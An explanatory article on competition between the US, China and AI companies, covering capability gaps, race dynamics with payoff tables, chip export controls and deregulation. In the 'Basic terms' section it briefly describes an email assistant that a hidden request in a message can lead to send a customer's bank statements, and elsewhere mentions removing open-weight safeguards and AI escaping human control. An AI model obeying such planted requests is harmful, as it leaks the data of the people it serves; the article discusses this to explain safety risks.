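# Competition over AI between states and companies, and its effects on safety and the international order

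## The competitors and what they compete for

States and companies are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems than their rivals and to put them to use sooner or more widely. The main states are the United States and China. The main companies are a handful of American developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a somewhat larger group of Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They compete for revenue, for economic and military power, and, as some of them see it, for control of a technology that could one day do most of the mental work people now do.

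### Basic terms

The systems in question are general-purpose, so the same model can write a letter, program a computer and analyse a photograph. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review advised by experts from more than 30 countries, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time, and a model at the frontier one spring is usually well behind it by the next.

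A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. Software feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve its predictions. Developers then refine the trained model for particular tasks and let it do more calculation before it answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains come increasingly from these later steps, though more computing power in the initial training still helps. All these steps, and serving customers afterwards, require compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

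AI might develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or into superintelligence, which would be far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so its statements about super intelligence don't necessarily refer to superhuman machines.

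Developers of closed models keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, sees benefits in open weights because users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it staying the same. But the developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Anyone can remove the safeguards, copy the files and run them unmonitored.

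Unsafe deployment means releasing a system, or using it inside the company, before reducing its known or suspected dangers to a level that the developer or a regulator has set. Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads a customer's email and sends replies. Its testers find that a stranger can hide a request for the customer's bank statements in an ordinary-looking message, and that the assistant sometimes sends them. The company's own rules forbid release with a fault like that, but a repair would take two months and a rival launches a similar product next week, so the company ships anyway. Companies mostly set this level themselves. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which state which precautions each dangerous capability triggers, and Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary.

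### Who competes

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the data centres these companies depend on, and the roles of supplier, investor and rival overlap. Google, for instance, has invested in Anthropic while selling a competing model.

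The Chinese developers named most often are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi. ByteDance and Tencent matter mainly for their large consumer businesses.

The Chinese and US governments both have plans for AI, and China's is older. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a bank's briefing for its clients, traces China's plan to a 2017 document that aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's latest Five-Year Plan also emphasises self-reliance in chips and computing power. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives priority to frontier innovation, energy and secure supply chains. The US Commerce Department licenses chip exports, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, including Chinese ones.

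These developers all depend on a few hardware firms. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Neither the United States nor China has the whole supply chain on its own territory, though the United States and its partners have far more of it than China does.

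Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia, but it is far behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, at 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) in a low-precision format, with Nvidia's Rubin R200, at 35 to 50 petaflops depending on the work. Some of this gap already shows in how much computation companies use to train models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that DeepSeek used about 3.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.1, released the next month. The xAI figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is nearly 140 times the DeepSeek figure.

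### What each side is strong in

According to JPMorganChase, American strategy concentrates on developing the best hardware and models, funded by private capital. Chinese strategy puts more weight on use at scale, through cheap models that are good enough, rapid adoption in domestic industry, and exports of Chinese systems to developing countries. The bank considers hardware the clearest American advantage and energy a growing Chinese one. It thinks the overall US lead is narrower and more fragile than most people assume.

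The American advantage in money is easy to document. According to the October count in *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's running tally (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Google for $195–205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135–145 billion. In the third quarter alone, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this money goes to AI equipment, but the largest part goes to chips and data centers.

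The spending has begun to strain even these companies' finances. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion for the third quarter, compared with $36.4 billion a year earlier. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027.

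China's strengths are harder to measure on a single scale, and analysts disagree about which ones matter. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that power will go to whoever builds AI into factories, ports and hospitals, and that marginally better models matter little for most industries. They think China may be years ahead at this. It deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and in 2024 it generated more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India together. They also cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

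In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several of the same advantages and finds that they do little for frontier models. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and more power cannot make up for a shortage of chips and memory, which she considers the binding constraint. Talent still flows mainly to the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China's supposed store of data doesn't help much either, because laboratories in both countries start with largely the same internet data, most of it Western.

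Qian's argument is persuasive about the frontier over the next few years. It doesn't refute Klaassen and McDonald's main claim, which is about the use of AI, because a country can lead at the frontier and trail in use, or the reverse.

### How large the gap is in late 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier by that measure was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The commonly cited estimate for 2026 instead compares open-weight models with closed ones. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

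The four months are an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which is different from how far China trails the United States. The two are easy to confuse because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. Tom's Hardware roughly equates them, starting from a Mozilla estimate for open-weight models and arriving at a gap between East and West. But the open-weight lag depends on what developers publish, while the gap between countries depends on what their developers can build. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, level with the best open-weight Chinese models of the time. OpenAI and the French company Mistral have both released open-weight models. If Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing their parameters, the open-weight lag would start to grow without any change in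 China's position. The open-weight lag roughly measures how long defenders have before anyone can run today's best capabilities without safeguards, whereas a general or an export official will care more about the gap between countries.

Estimates also depend on the task. In July 2026 AISI put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. The tests covered only cyber skills, using 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and longer simulated attacks on company networks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from November 2025 to February 2026. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then made some of the largest jumps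 in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and it is unknown how soon open-weight developers will repeat them.

That same month, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular text ranking at a 40% lower price. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have disappeared. A week after the release, two government testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 exercises in exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. Although these results are preliminary, cover only one field, and were obtained with the American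 models' safeguards switched off to see their full ability, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that America's lead is gone.

Broader tests by CAISI support the same conclusion. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the US frontier overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It also found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

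The gap looks much smaller when measured in percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) says that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence who in October put the difference at 3% on LiveBench, a public test, down from 15% earlier in the year. The scores were 81.1 and 83.4, but only three of LiveBench's top fifteen models were Chinese. A difference of a few points near the top of a test can represent many months of work or very little. Public tests may also make the trailing models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the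 gap between open and closed models by almost half.

The newest figures suggest that the gap has stopped shrinking. On 16 October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of tests, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The index had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. Tom's Hardware, which reported the scores, estimated that the gap could reach nine months if American developers continue to block distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's answers. Most of the 2026 estimates given in months fall between four and nine.

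### Two contests

States and companies compete for different things. States want stronger armed forces, more productive industry and influence over the technology other countries adopt. Companies want customers, investors and researchers, and their closest rivals are usually in the same country. In the November ranking, practically every leading Western developer stood between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a month's delay at Anthropic would benefit OpenAI or Google well before it benefited anyone in Beijing. Chinese developers also compete with one another, in a price war in a home market with more than 1,100 large language models, according to The Business Times.

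Chips connect the two contests most directly, because a company that cannot get them falls behind commercially and its country falls behind with it. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases since the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms. Export licences also affect American companies, since they determine what Nvidia may sell in China. JPMorganChase notes that leading AI firms have lobbied Washington, arguing that lost sales mean less money for staying at the frontier. Government contracts give a developer revenue and give the state an interest in that developer's success. Regulation can shift the balance between companies even when its purpose is safety. A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports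 that the framework does not so far extend to open-weight models. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic therefore face an extra step that the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models do not.

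## What makes competition a race

American officials usually call this competition a race. The word covers several quite different situations, and in some of them a competitor gains nothing by hurrying.

### Four kinds of contest

Most rivals are in ordinary competition. Two bakeries on the same street compete for customers, but the one that opened second can still make a good living. In a race for a prize, the first to finish takes most of the reward. If two drug companies are working on the same molecule, the one that files its patent a week earlier may get exclusive rights for many years, and the other may have wasted its money. In an arms race, each state adds weapons because the other has, and this can go on for decades without anybody winning. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards in response to each other, as when two ports keep cutting safety inspections to attract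 each other's ships.

Three questions help to tell these apart. Is there a large reward for being first? Does each side adjust its speed to the other's? Is one side's gain the other's loss? If the answer to the first two is yes, the competition is a race in the strict sense. An arms race doesn't need a reward for being first, so an argument that nobody can win the AI race doesn't rule out an AI arms race. The third answer indicates how much room there is for a deal. If the same accident could destroy both sides, both can benefit from slowing down, even if each badly wants to win.

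For AI, the answers depend on which contest one has in mind.

| Contest | Large reward for being first? | Does each side adjust its speed? | One side's gain the other's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese work towards AGI | Possibly huge, but disputed | The US yes, China doubtful | Partly |
| Spread of AI through industry | Small | Little | Mostly no, except in exports |
| Self-sufficiency in chips | Small | Yes | Largely yes |
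| US companies against one another | Uncertain | Yes | Partly |

AGI might be able to do AI research itself, so whoever built it first might turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, doubt this in *The AI Race Isn't Real* because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson also expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns because hardware and electricity are limited.

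Leaks give good reason to doubt a permanent lead, but how much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the normal pace, a country four months behind would lack more than three years of ordinary progress. Even then, the race would not be purely zero-sum, because an AI that escaped human control would endanger both sides.

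The spread of AI through industry looks much more like ordinary competition. Klaassen and McDonald count 18 fully automated port terminals in China and another 27 under construction. An American port that automates five years later still gets most of the benefit. Being early may matter somewhat more in exports, because countries that build on one supplier's chips and models may be slow to switch. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI products show few of the network effects that keep customers with the first seller.

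The competition over chips is closer to an arms race than to a patent race. China wants a supply that Washington can't cut off. A Chinese chip serves that purpose even if Nvidia sold a better one years earlier, so there is no prize for being first. But each side responds to the other, and every chip that China can make for itself weakens American export controls.

American AI companies clearly watch one another. After OpenAI released o1, competitors redirected their research towards reasoning models, and Meta reportedly set up engineering teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. The benefit of being first is less clear. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017, but OpenAI later overtook it. Customers can switch models cheaply, and the leading companies change places almost monthly. Still, a lead of a few months may bring contracts,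 investors and researchers, which could be enough to make a company hurry even if it doesn't expect a lasting monopoly.

### The claim that the United States and China are racing

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. Under President Biden, several officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration restricted chip exports to China partly because of this belief.

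In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of the top recommendation among its 32. It wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission also described the two countries as "neck and neck", but the sentence quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* was about emerging technologies in general, and the leader varied by technology. In January 2025, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* found that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most politicians in Washington still wanted to preserve a general technological advantage, which doesn't require racing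 to AGI.

The Trump administration has used the language of racing more openly. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026, while several AI executives were calling for a slower pace, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. Companies in many ordinary industries also try to stay ahead, but Trump's phrase implies that there is a prize for winning.

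Those who see AI competition as a race have a serious argument. If there is even a modest chance that whoever builds AGI first will dominate permanently, whoever comes second could be permanently subordinate. Beijing's present priorities then offer little reassurance, because they could change. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which was widely read in Washington, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected the Chinese Communist Party to start taking AGI seriously, and he called for a trillion-dollar American build-out to stay ahead of China.

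### Doubts about the rhetoric and the analogies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made the most detailed case against this picture. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

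Some AI companies and investors have cited competition with China when seeking public money or looser rules. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. When California considered a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

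People can profit from a true warning, so none of this proves the claim false. But it is a reason to look for evidence from China itself and to give less weight to how many Americans repeat the claim.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, but they see a danger of arms races in its military applications. Some model AI competition as a mixture of a nuclear arms race and a patent race.

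The Manhattan Project also shows the limits of secrecy. In a work included in Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies penetrated the project. He expects that even if AI developers matched the project's security, rival teams would stay close behind.

The Trump administration prefers to compare AI competition to the space race, which had a clear finish when American astronauts landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no such endpoint. A power could win for good only by crippling its rival permanently, which would mean conquest or something close to it. Their objection is sound if AI competition is seen as a race for a prize, except in the case of runaway self-improvement, but it hardly applies if the competition is seen as an arms race. The space race comparison may be more useful for understanding motives. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart stresses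 how much prestige drove the two superpowers, and prestige can make governments hurry towards a goal of little practical value.

Even Klaassen and McDonald, who think that industrial use matters more than having the best models, describe a "deployment race" that the West must win. Their own evidence suggests a long competition in which patience and public trust matter more than being first.

### Whether hurrying pays

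In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked whether racing is in a competitor's interest. She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under everybody.

A small example illustrates her argument. Countries A and B can each develop AGI carefully, which for simplicity carries no risk, or sprint. The first to arrive gains 10 and the second gains 0, or each gains 5 if they arrive together. A disaster leaves each country with −20 instead. The chance of disaster is 10% if one country sprints and 20% if both do. If A sprints alone, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The other figures for A follow in the same way, with higher risks in the lower rows.

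| A's expected result | Both careful | Only A sprints | Only B sprints | Both sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk 10%, or 20% if both sprint | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| Disaster risk 30%, or 50% if both sprint | 5 | 1 | −6 | −7.5 |
| The same high risk, but coming second costs 10 | 5 | 1 | −13 | −7.5 |

At low risk, A does better by sprinting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both sprint and end up with 0 when they could have had 5. People usually have this trap in mind when they call AI an arms race. At high risk, A does better by being careful whatever B does, even if A is completely selfish. Grace doesn't claim to know the true numbers. She argues, and repeats in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

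She adds that a company's payoffs can differ from society's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a lot to the researchers and investors involved, so they may rush when everyone else would prefer them to go slower. Unlike the players in a simple game, companies and governments can also talk, make commitments and check whether others keep them.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view, that states will race even when catastrophe is likely because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. The bottom row of the table shows A's best choices when defeat would be very harmful. A should now sprint if B sprints, but should still be careful if B is careful. In this example, fear of losing therefore starts a race only if A also expects B to sprint.

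### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to build superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

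Other evidence also suggests that the Chinese government isn't pursuing AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI in the economy. Transformer also found no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI.

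However, China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a report that Beijing told its leading AI specialists to avoid travel to the United States. The travel warning, at least, resembles the kind of control that Rendall and colleagues find largely missing.

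The wording of the Five-Year Plan is weaker evidence than the English translation suggests, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The companies' ambitions are stronger evidence, but their funding is limited. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

A country short of chips would behave much like one that had no wish to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If these shortages are the main reason for their restraint, it could end when the shortages do. Rendall and colleagues' claim is well supported as a description of the Chinese government's visible conduct in 2026, but it is a poor basis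 for predicting what the government would do with ten times as many chips.

### Whether belief in a race can create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if there was no real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up this point. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), Werner argues that an us-versus-them framing gives China a reason to join the race. Arbel and Tokson describe the result as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

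The table shows when a mistaken belief could start a race. In the top row, the countries race whatever they believe about each other, and in the middle row, neither should race even if it is sure the other will. A country's choice depends on what it believes about the other only in the bottom row. There, if A wrongly thinks B is racing, A races too, which gives B a good reason to do the same.

Chips come closest to a real example. Fear of Chinese AI helped bring about American export controls on chips. The controls gave China a stronger reason to make its own, although it had wanted a domestic industry long before. The rhetoric may also weaken advocates of caution in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained to Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, that the first line of the American plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails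 in China.

Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, but nine years later there is still no clear sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. So far, the belief in a race has had its most obvious effects in the United States, where it has helped to justify export controls, military spending and lighter regulation.

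## How rivalry changes what governments and companies build

Officials and executives have cited the rivalry between the United States and China to justify many decisions. They might have made some of these decisions anyway, since chip sales, data centres and defence contracts are worth a lot of money. American controls on chip exports show how hard it is to tell whether rivalry drove a decision. Successive governments have tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again, each time citing the same goal of staying ahead of China.

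### American chip controls

The US Commerce Department issued the first broad export controls in October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, transactions for supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department said it wanted to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. It set the limits using a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, as Gupta and Reddie (2026) explain in *The LLM Mirage*. Officials can check these figures for a shipment, but they can hardly check what a laboratory in China does with the chips afterwards.

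These controls came a month before ChatGPT, so the popularity of chatbots did not prompt them. Transformer traces them to a small group of officials and advisers who already regarded AI as decisive for national power. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the White House, had argued that computing power gave the United States a more durable advantage than data or algorithms because advanced chip production is so concentrated. Rivalry is a convincing explanation for this first step, since the controls cost American chip companies sales and it is hard to see which industry would have asked for them.

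A chip could stay within the 2022 export limits by calculating quickly but communicating slowly, so in October 2023 the US Commerce Department replaced its test of communication speed with one of performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the department also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries. In December 2024 the department added restrictions on chipmaking, again giving weapons and military uses of AI as the reason, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

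In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate the spread of AI worldwide. The "diffusion rule" of January 2025 gave close allies easy access to advanced chips, set quotas for most other countries and denied access to China and other adversaries. It also required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) gives the rule's official goal as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing trustworthy foreign buyers access. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it burdened American companies and harmed diplomatic relations.

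The new administration then required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In December 2025, however, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

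The department wrote this opening into the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse any application to sell such chips to China. Now they judge each application on its merits if the seller meets certain conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, the sale must not delay deliveries to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a product such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The department justified the change by the need to preserve American leadership in AI, which had also been the reason for keeping the chips out.

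The argument for the reversal is respectable. David Sacks thinks it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger incentive to build its own. Several Trump officials also reject the idea that AGI is close. If AGI is not close, delaying China by a few years matters less, and holding a large share of the world market matters more. But Nvidia, which called the controls misguided, also stood to earn a great deal from the reversal, and the government was to take a cut. Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington never defined which military uses of AI the controls should prevent, so officials had no agreed standard of evidence to meet before relaxing them, and the debate turned into a negotiation over business interests. Their account explains why the policy was so easy to reverse better than it explains why the department attached so many conditions.

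Trade diplomacy is another possible explanation. In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. In November, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended this rule for one year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A government that considered every control essential to winning a race would probably not give one up during trade talks.

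On 14 July 2026, seven months after Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been only "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Slow licensing in Washington or reluctance among Chinese buyers could explain the low exports, so they are weak evidence that the administration had changed its mind.

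### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies had found another source of computing power in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Chinese companies could not legally buy these chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department's guidance had long treated providing computing power as a service outside its rules.

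On 16 November 2026 the department released an interim rule on such remote access, due to take effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), calculates that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

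That is a small number for frontier AI. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 750 chips would need about four and a half months to do as much calculation as went into DeepSeek-V3.1, by Epoch AI's estimate, and more than fifty years to match Grok 4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a modest model or serve some customers, but it needs a licensed supplier for anything near the frontier. Data centres that share work count as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run among several sites.

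The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they report monthly. This exemption could be justified on security grounds, since Washington has more power over American companies, but it also gives American cloud providers an advantage over competitors in Southeast Asia.

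US agencies seem to have disagreed about the rule. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of an internal split in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Days later, after Congress released information about Commerce's approvals of chip sales by Nvidia and AMD, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The administration had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad while still letting some of them buy chips for use at home.

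### China as an argument against regulation

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, proposes removing regulatory barriers, discouraging US states from regulating AI, speeding up permits for data centres and buying more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar arguments from Washington, including the claim that the United States will beat China by out-innovating it and should not impose European-style rules on its developers.

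Some of these arguments came after the decisions they were meant to support. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some developers to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks later said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 may have been a good argument for the decision, but the timing makes it very unlikely to have prompted it.

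In another case, the order of events makes rivalry a more plausible cause. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order asking developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models so that officials could look for cybersecurity risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites reports that developers would have provided the models voluntarily, between 14 and 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing ceremony on the day it was scheduled. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

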